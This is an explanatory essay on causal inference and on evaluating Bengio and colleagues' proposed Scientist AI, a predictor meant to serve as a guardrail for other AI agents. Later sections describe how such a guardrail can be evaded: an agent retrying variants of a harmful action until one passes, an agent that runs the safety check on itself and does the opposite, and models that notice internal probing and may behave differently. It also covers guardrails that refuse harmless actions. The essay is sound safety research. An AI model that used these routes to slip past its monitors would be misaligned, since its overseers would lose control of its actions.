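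If a unit stays the same over time, a question about its past can become one about its future. Tian and Pearl consider this assumption well justified for physical devices, whose hidden characteristics are often fixed, and a fair approximation for patients' genes, but weaker for economies, which outside events constantly disturb. In their example, Mr. B avoided the drug at issue in the lawsuit and survived, and is now thinking of taking it. The combined data put his risk of death between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. A trial that gave the drug to a random sample of surviving non-users would directly measure the risk for people like him.

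A researcher can treat one identical twin and use the other's outcome as a stand-in for what would have happened to the first without treatment. This requires assuming that the two people are alike, rather than that one person stays the same. Researchers can partly check this assumption with pairs in which neither twin is treated. If outcomes often differ within these pairs, the untreated twin is a poor stand-in.

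### The dispute over untestable counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that counterfactuals no experiment could refute are "metaphysical", and that causal analysis should do without them. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) apply this argument to medicine. They object to choosing treatments by considering what would have happened under the treatment a patient did not receive, and call this "dangerously misguided". They think ordinary decision theory, which considers only the outcomes that actually follow each action, is enough.

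Suppose recovery in the 60–40 trial means survival, and a hospital considers causing a death twice as bad as failing to prevent one, so it treats only if the share of patients helped is more than twice the share harmed. Under the no-harm model, the hospital treats everyone. Under the mixed model, treatment helps 60 per cent and harms 40 per cent, so the hospital treats no one, and 60 per cent of patients die instead of 40 per cent. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general criticism that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactuals will usually lead to more deaths.

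*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that such preferences are coherent, and that statisticians shouldn't dictate which ethical or legal considerations a decision-maker may take into account. Some people do think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. But even with coherent preferences, the hospital can't tell from the trial whether its rule favors treatment, because the rule does so only if the share of patients helped is below 40 per cent, and the trial is consistent with any share from 20 to 60 per cent.

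Dawid and Senn's argument is therefore strongest for a planner who cares only about results, because such a planner needs only interventional predictions. It is weaker for a court deciding whether a drug killed someone, because that question is counterfactual.

Pearl's side answers the charge that counterfactuals are metaphysical by pointing out that many are testable. Shpitser and Pearl argue that only someone who takes counterfactuals seriously can work out which ones experiments settle, and which assumptions would settle the others. The effect of treatment on the patients who chose it is one of the testable ones, but a trial can only narrow the share of patients helped to a range. De Lara accepts that any single answer within such a range is a choice, and proposes a way of writing causal models that keeps this choice separate from the parts that experiments can test. Analysts can then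 change the choice without affecting the model's predictions about trials.

The range may also shrink as researchers measure more variables. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2022) shows that combining datasets can rule out some SCMs that agree with every experiment on the original variables, even if no dataset contains all the variables.

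Suppose the trial treated half its patients. In a second study of similar patients, half were also treated at random, but the study recorded only whether each patient carried a particular gene and whether they recovered, not whether they were treated. Half the patients carry the gene, and 90 per cent of carriers recovered, compared with 10 per cent of non-carriers. Since half the non-carriers were treated, at most 20 per cent of treated non-carriers can have recovered. But 60 per cent of all treated patients recovered, which is possible only if every treated carrier and exactly 20 per cent of treated non-carriers did. So 80 per cent of untreated carriers and no untreated non-carriers recovered.

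The treatment harms no one, because carriers always recover with it and non-carriers never recover without it. The second study therefore rules out the mixed model and narrows the range for the share helped to a single value, 20 per cent. These numbers are extreme, and most second datasets would narrow the range less. The argument assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the gene and the treatment are independent.

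### Auditing a counterfactual claim

Suppose a hospital's world model estimates that a treatment helps 45 per cent of patients, harms 15 per cent, and has an average effect of 20 percentage points. An evaluator can first check whether these figures are consistent. The average effect should equal the share helped minus the share harmed, which is 30 points, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.

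*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three rules that hold in every SCM and can serve as further checks:

- **Effectiveness.** A variable that someone sets to a value has that value.
- **Composition.** If treatment would bring a patient's temperature down to 37 degrees anyway, also holding it at 37 changes nothing else. The consistency condition from back-door adjustment is a special case.
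- **Reversibility.** If holding the temperature at 37 would give a pulse of 70, and holding the pulse at 70 would give a temperature of 37, then the pulse is 70 when nobody holds either. This matters mainly in systems with feedback.

A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong, since the no-harm and mixed models both satisfy them.

Suppose the developers correct the share harmed to 25 per cent. The figures are now consistent with each other and with the trial, which allows a share helped of 20 to 60 per cent. They also fit the records of patients' own choices, which narrow that range to 30 to 50 per cent. The evaluator should then ask what supports an answer of 45 per cent rather than 35. The developers might point to a second dataset or to an assumption about the noise, and doctors can judge whether it is plausible for this illness. If the developers can't point to anything, the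 hospital should report the range of 30 to 50 per cent.

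## How a Scientist AI's causal claims could earn trust

The Scientist AI would answer causal questions with probabilities. A hospital might ask whether a drug prevents strokes and get a probability of 0.9. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue mathematically that such an answer would be honest, meaning that it would depend only on the system's data and starting assumptions. The hospital also needs to know whether about nine in ten claims given that probability are true, which requires a different kind of evidence.

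### The design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They hoped it would help scientists, block dangerous actions by AI agents and support research on safer AI. Bengio and colleagues turned the proposal into a mathematical framework in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

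The framework uses statements that are true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Each hypothesis is a causal model, written as a program that takes any statement and returns an equation for whether it is true, given its direct causes and independent noise. The program represents an SCM with far too many variables to write out. Each model starts with a prior probability, perhaps higher for shorter programs, and Bayes' rule then gives a posterior probability that is raised for models that explain the data well. The ideal answer to a question is the average of all the models' answers, weighted by their posterior probabilities. No computer could calculate this exactly, so developers would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it.

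Before training, software would turn raw text into records of who claimed what. If a website claims that aspirin cures colds, the software records only that the website made this claim on a certain date. "Aspirin cures colds" is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Only direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. A second network, the Explainer, generates possible explanations for each record, which must include the claim being true. The paper lists requirements for the conversion software but doesn't provide an algorithm.

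Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. If a forecast causes a bank run, developers must not use the run to adjust that Predictor or to choose between versions of it. They may only add it to the dataset for a later version. Separate code, which people can audit, does any planning and acting.

### What the design assumes about causes

One assumption is that at least one of the candidate models is correct. Bengio and colleagues consider this reasonable because programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory. But they define a correct model as one that gives the true probabilities of what happens, without mentioning what would happen under interventions. They acknowledge that some models with different arrows are indistinguishable, such as one in which a person's mass in kilograms determines their mass in pounds and one in which the reverse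 is true. That case is harmless because nobody can change the mass in kilograms without changing the mass in pounds. Models A and B of the headache diaries also make the same predictions as long as nobody interferes, but the tablet works in only one of them.

The data must also become informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it must provide as much evidence about the causal models as all observable facts together would. Observable facts are those with some chance of entering the dataset, plus anything that follows from them. If only diaries can ever enter the dataset, diaries alone meet this requirement, and models A and B keep their prior odds forever. If somebody will eventually hand out tablets at random and report the results, the requirement covers those results too. How strict the requirement is therefore depends on which experiments people actually run.

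The Predictor must treat its own published predictions as interventions, which can change the future but are not evidence about the past. (The 2025 proposal suggested instead having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.) Developers could teach this with training examples written in do-notation, generated from pieces of candidate causal diagrams, and with small real cases in which a forecast affected the outcome it predicted. The paper's formal language does not yet include do-statements, but Bengio and colleagues sketch how to add them and leave the details for later.

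An evaluator can test whether a predictor interprets do-notation correctly by asking about the causes of an action. Suppose the pipe in the earlier example is empty half the time, and operators open the valve only when it is empty. The probability that the pipe is empty, given that the valve is open, is 1. Given do(open the valve), it is still 0.5, because forcing the valve open doesn't drain the pipe. A predictor that answers 1 to both questions is treating the action as evidence that the pipe is empty. One that answers correctly has learned the notation, but it may still have the wrong causal diagram, because training examples generated from a wrong diagram can use the notation correctly and still give the wrong effects.

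Finally, every future event must come from a mechanism that also produced some past event. The laws of physics meet this condition, but the patterns that people can measure often don't. The customers in Pearl's pricing example may respond differently to a new price rise, even though the physics of their brains hasn't changed. And even if the mechanism stays the same, last year's diaries can't show whether the tablet or the type of headache will cause recovery next year if they can't show which caused it last year.

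### What the accuracy claims cover

Some statements follow from the observed data, such as the result of a calculation. For these, Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor can classify statements as true, false or unknown about as well as the ideal posterior would with unlimited data. They note that most statements do not follow from the data in this way.

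For the rest, including statements about people's intentions, the claim is about the posterior itself. Although we may never learn whether a witness meant to deceive a court, a dataset and a prior mathematically determine whether the posterior probability that he did is below 0.1. With enough computing power, the Predictor should get such facts right. Claims about causes usually belong in this group unless experiments have settled them.

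Users can allow for the Predictor's approximation errors by leaving a margin. If a hospital will act only when the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent, and the Predictor is within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, the hospital should require the Predictor's estimate to be below 0.7 per cent. The margin does not protect the hospital if the posterior itself is wrong.

Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of model A, and the dataset contains only diaries, which can't change those odds. A perfect Predictor would then report a 0.9 probability that the tablet works. If model B is true, the tablet doesn't work, even though 0.9 correctly reflects the prior and the data.

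### What the safety theorem leaves open

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail that blocks risky outputs, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion.

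Nobody can compute R or C directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the example is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

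A single causal error can lead to the same mistake in many places, even without a hidden goal. If the posterior favors a model in which opening a certain valve is safe, a faithful Predictor will underestimate the danger at every plant with that valve. These mistakes fall outside the theorem because it defines dangerous Predictors using the posterior's probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They also exclude mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

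If the theorem's premises hold, we have reason to believe that no hidden goal shaped an answer. Whether the answer is causally correct depends on whether anyone has collected data that can distinguish the competing hypotheses.

### Reported experiments, simplicity and caution

Bengio and colleagues' design partly answers the objection in three ways, though they don't discuss it in quite these terms. The dataset includes reports of experiments, the prior favors simple explanations, and the Predictor should be cautious where the posterior is uncertain.

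Reported experiments are the strongest of the three. In the earlier example, 50 recoveries among 100 randomly chosen customers favored model B by more than 500 million to one. A written report of the trial is weaker evidence because somebody may have invented it. If one report in a thousand is invented, and invented reports give this result as often as real trials would under model B, the report still favors model B by about 1,000 to one.

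Publication bias weakens such reports further. Suppose a trial finds a significant benefit 80 per cent of the time if a remedy works and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't, and journals publish every trial that finds a benefit but only a tenth of the others. A reader who takes five published successes at face value will multiply the odds that the remedy works by 16⁵, or about a million. But among published trials, 98 per cent would report a benefit if the remedy works and 34 per cent if it doesn't, so if nobody knows how many trials took place, the five successes should multiply the odds by only about 180.

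The framework can represent this problem because it models how statements are selected for the dataset. An ideal posterior would account for missing trials. Doing that well requires evidence of how many are missing, which trial registries can supply.

Simplicity is a less reliable guide. If a hidden confounder adds 10 bits to the length of a program, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, model A starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 over model B. A system trained only on diaries will then be 99.9 per cent sure that the tablet works, even though hidden confounders are common in medicine. If model B is true, a trial of about 31 randomly chosen customers would typically bring the odds back to even, so a strong preference for simplicity does the most harm where there are no experiments.

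Bengio and colleagues also expect a Scientist AI to favor true explanations, because a single fact can explain many people's claims. But a shared confounder can also explain why many people agree. If doctors in ten countries all give a certain drug to healthier patients, they may all report that patients on it live longer, even if the drug has no effect.

Caution doesn't solve this problem. In the paper, a Predictor is cautious if it is rarely much more confident than the posterior. If the posterior probability of a claim is 99.9 per cent because of the prior, a cautious Predictor can also assign it 99.9 per cent.

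An evaluator can check the system's prior odds only across many confounded questions, not on a single one. Suppose the system knows 100 remedies only from patient records and gives each a 90 per cent chance of working. If its view of confounding is realistic, trials should confirm about 90 of them. If trials confirm only 70, the system underestimates how often hidden causes make ineffective remedies look effective. It could learn that rate from comparisons like the 106 pairs of drug trials and emulations described earlier, though researchers don't choose which remedies to test at random. Because the dataset is fixed, the evaluator can find out exactly which trials the system has read and test it on later ones.

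The 2025 proposal also suggests using the Predictor's probabilities to design experiments, which wouldn't require an AI agent. If models A and B are equally likely, one more diary should provide no information about which is right, whereas giving a tablet to a randomly chosen customer should provide about 0.07 bits on average. People still have to run the experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where computers can check many candidate solutions at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A Scientist AI's knowledge of drugs would therefore grow no faster than laboratories and clinics could test its hypotheses.

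### Predicting the harm an action would cause

The Scientist AI's use as a guardrail is probably the hardest to validate. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI system's action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. This is also the first planned use, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article about LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI.

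Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or introduces a new weakness. Engineers can check the first two by installing the patch on a copy of the system. The third is harder, because a weakness can go unnoticed for years. A good record on service interruptions would therefore be little reason to trust the estimates for new weaknesses. Lu and Bengio also want independent verifiers and ordinary software controls to check actions, but they report no tests of the combination.

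The threshold's scale also affects which outputs the guardrail blocks. In the 2026 paper, the guardrail calculates the difference between the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), if the system releases an output and the log-odds if it withholds the output. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block an output that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million, a log-odds increase of 1.1, but allow one that raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, an increase of 0.8. An evaluator should therefore ask for both probabilities as well as the difference in log-odds.

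Small increases can also add up. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would allow 50 actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.09. If the increases add, the odds of harm rise 90-fold, from one in 10,000 to nearly one in 100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a series of acceptable outputs can create an unacceptable risk, and they require a separate check for this. They also assume that withholding an output is the safe choice, which would not be true if the guardrail blocked an urgent treatment.

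An agent that can try again may find the guardrail's mistakes. If it proposes ten versions of a harmful action, and the guardrail independently misjudges each with probability 5 per cent, at least one gets through about 40 per cent of the time. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can classify every agent correctly as safe or unsafe. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. With this agent, a guardrail that refuses whenever it is unsure would err only by refusing something harmless. The result doesn't show how often errors would occur in practice, but it is a reason not to let agents run the guardrail themselves.

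### Learning from refused actions

Suppose a guardrail reviews 1,000 actions and refuses 100. The other 900 go ahead, so people can count the harms it missed, if they notice them. The refused actions never happen, so nobody sees which refusals were false alarms. Randomly allowing some refused actions would let people estimate how many were, as with the rejected options in the section on scoring. That may be acceptable for low-risk actions, such as sending a clumsy email, but it would be reckless for dangerous ones, such as opening a valve on a full pipe.

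Engineers can test whether a guardrail is too cautious by simulating some of the actions it refused. If they choose 50 at random from those they can simulate safely, and none does harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on the harm rate in that group is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 6 per cent. Whether this shows excess caution depends on the harm probabilities the guardrail predicted. If it gave each action a 30 per cent chance of harm, the probability of seeing no harm in 50 runs would be about one in 56 million, so the guardrail is clearly too cautious with this group. If it gave each a 2 per cent chance, that probability would be 36 per cent, and the result would be consistent with its predictions.

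Engineers would need 299 harmless results to bring the upper limit on the probability of harm down to 1 per cent, and about 30,000 to bring it down to one in 10,000. No number of such results would show that more serious actions are safe. We can learn little about an attack on a power grid by deleting files on a copy of a server, and the most dangerous actions tend to be those nobody can simulate well.

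The simulator needs testing too. Engineers can run 50 actions known to have caused real harm and count how many also cause harm in the simulation. If only 30 do, the simulator misses 40 per cent of harms, and the upper limit for the refused actions rises from about 6 to about 10 per cent, assuming it misses harms from refused actions equally often. Engineers should also build the simulator from different evidence than the Predictor uses. If both rely on records in which operators opened the valve only on empty pipes, both may predict that opening it on a full pipe is safe.

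When an action could cause grave harm, evaluators may have to test each step toward that harm separately. Suppose an explosion requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 uses in tests. If the failures are independent, the risk is one in a million. But if a power cut disables all three once in 10,000 uses, the risk is about 100 times greater. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal this, so evaluators also have to look for common causes of failure.

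### Evidence so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers, two of which set out the ideas behind the Scientist AI. The third reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, during one sentence and then asked the models which sentence it was, which they could easily identify. This result is relevant to safety testing, but it doesn't show whether causal predictions are accurate. The Be Giant article reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

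LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the mid-2026 paper, describes a safety case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test them. In the paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X". They also suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar levels of error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. These experiments would test the system's grasp of language and the safety theorem, so evaluators would still need to compare its causal predictions with randomized trials.

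Researchers have also started to test whether existing language models reason in the way the design requires. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's direct answer matches the average of its answers over possible explanations. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent chance that a pipe is full, and puts the risk of harm from opening the valve at 90 per cent if the pipe is full and 5 per cent if it is empty. The overall risk should then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22 per cent. If the model answers 30 per cent when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares models' probabilities with exact Bayesian answers and measures whether the errors lead to worse choices of experiment.

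Tests like these measure how closely a system follows the rules of probability. A system that fails them can't be approximating the posterior well, but a system could pass and still be wrong about causes, since models A and B both give perfectly consistent probabilities.

### What inspecting the model can add

The Scientist AI could return the explanations behind an answer, with their probabilities. If the answer is that opening a valve is safe, but the explanation doesn't mention whether the pipe is full, an engineer can notice the omission before anyone opens the valve. The engineer could then add "the pipe is full" to the question and check whether the estimated risk rises.

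A written explanation may not be what produced the answer. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to calculate answers from the stated explanations when it uses the Explainer, and they penalize inconsistencies between the two. They admit that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may contain information that its explanations leave out. Researchers can look for such information by altering internal activations and seeing which answers change. The LawZero experiment suggests that researchers should also check whether the model detects the alteration, since it may then behave differently.

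*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a flaw that inspecting the learned causal graph can expose. The paper studies planners that use a learned model to predict the result of each possible action and discard actions that look unsafe. An earlier version of the work had reported that a model designed to learn causal structure reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer. But in every run, the causal model had learned an empty graph, with no arrows. To pass the test, it only had to predict that a variable set to a value would take that value. The Transformer had failed because the unsafe values were outside its training range. The newer study defines harm by a variable further down the causal chain from the action.

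Inspection can therefore show that a system got a good score for the wrong reason. It can't replace experiments, because a researcher who found a perfect copy of model A inside the Predictor still wouldn't know whether aspirin works.

### Matching trust to the kind of claim

Evaluators should grade each kind of claim separately, because one system can be reliable about some kinds and unreliable about others. The table gives the main evidence for each.

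| Claim | Raises trust | Lowers trust | Abstain when |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen if nobody interferes | Calibrated forecasts of events after the dataset ends | Different answers to reworded questions | Conditions have changed since the data ended |
| Effect of an action that trials have tested | Correct forecasts of later trials, after allowing for noise | Signs of many unpublished trials | The new setting differs in ways that could change the effect |
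| Effect of an action known only from records | Calibration on many similar claims that trials later tested | Failed negative controls, or an answer that depends on the prior | Plausible priors lead to different decisions |
| Effect of an action nobody has tried | Success on whole kinds of action left out of training | Poor results on the least familiar actions | A mistake would be irreversible |
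| Harm from a refused action | Accurate estimates for both harmful and harmless actions in an independent simulator | Missed harms, or many false alarms | No safe test resembles the action |
| What would have happened in a single case | An answer within the experimental bounds and a defensible assumption that narrows them | An answer outside the bounds | The evidence supports only a range |

How the system should abstain depends on the claim. For a counterfactual, it can report the range that the evidence supports. For an action that nobody can test safely, it can refer the decision to a person and block the action until they decide. If blocking is also dangerous, as with an urgent treatment, that person needs estimates of the harm from allowing the action and from blocking it.

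Suppose the system gives the hospital an answer of 0.9 for the stroke drug, based only on patient records. The evaluator finds 100 earlier claims of this kind to which the system gave a probability of 0.9, and trials confirmed 70 of them. If the drug resembles the earlier ones, the hospital should treat the answer as roughly 0.7. That may be enough to justify a trial but not to change every patient's treatment. The trial would provide much better evidence about the drug than the system's record on other drugs.

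The evaluator has to repeat this work for each new version of the system. Once developers add the trials used to test one version to the next version's dataset, the new version may answer questions about them correctly from memory, so the evaluator will need newer trials.
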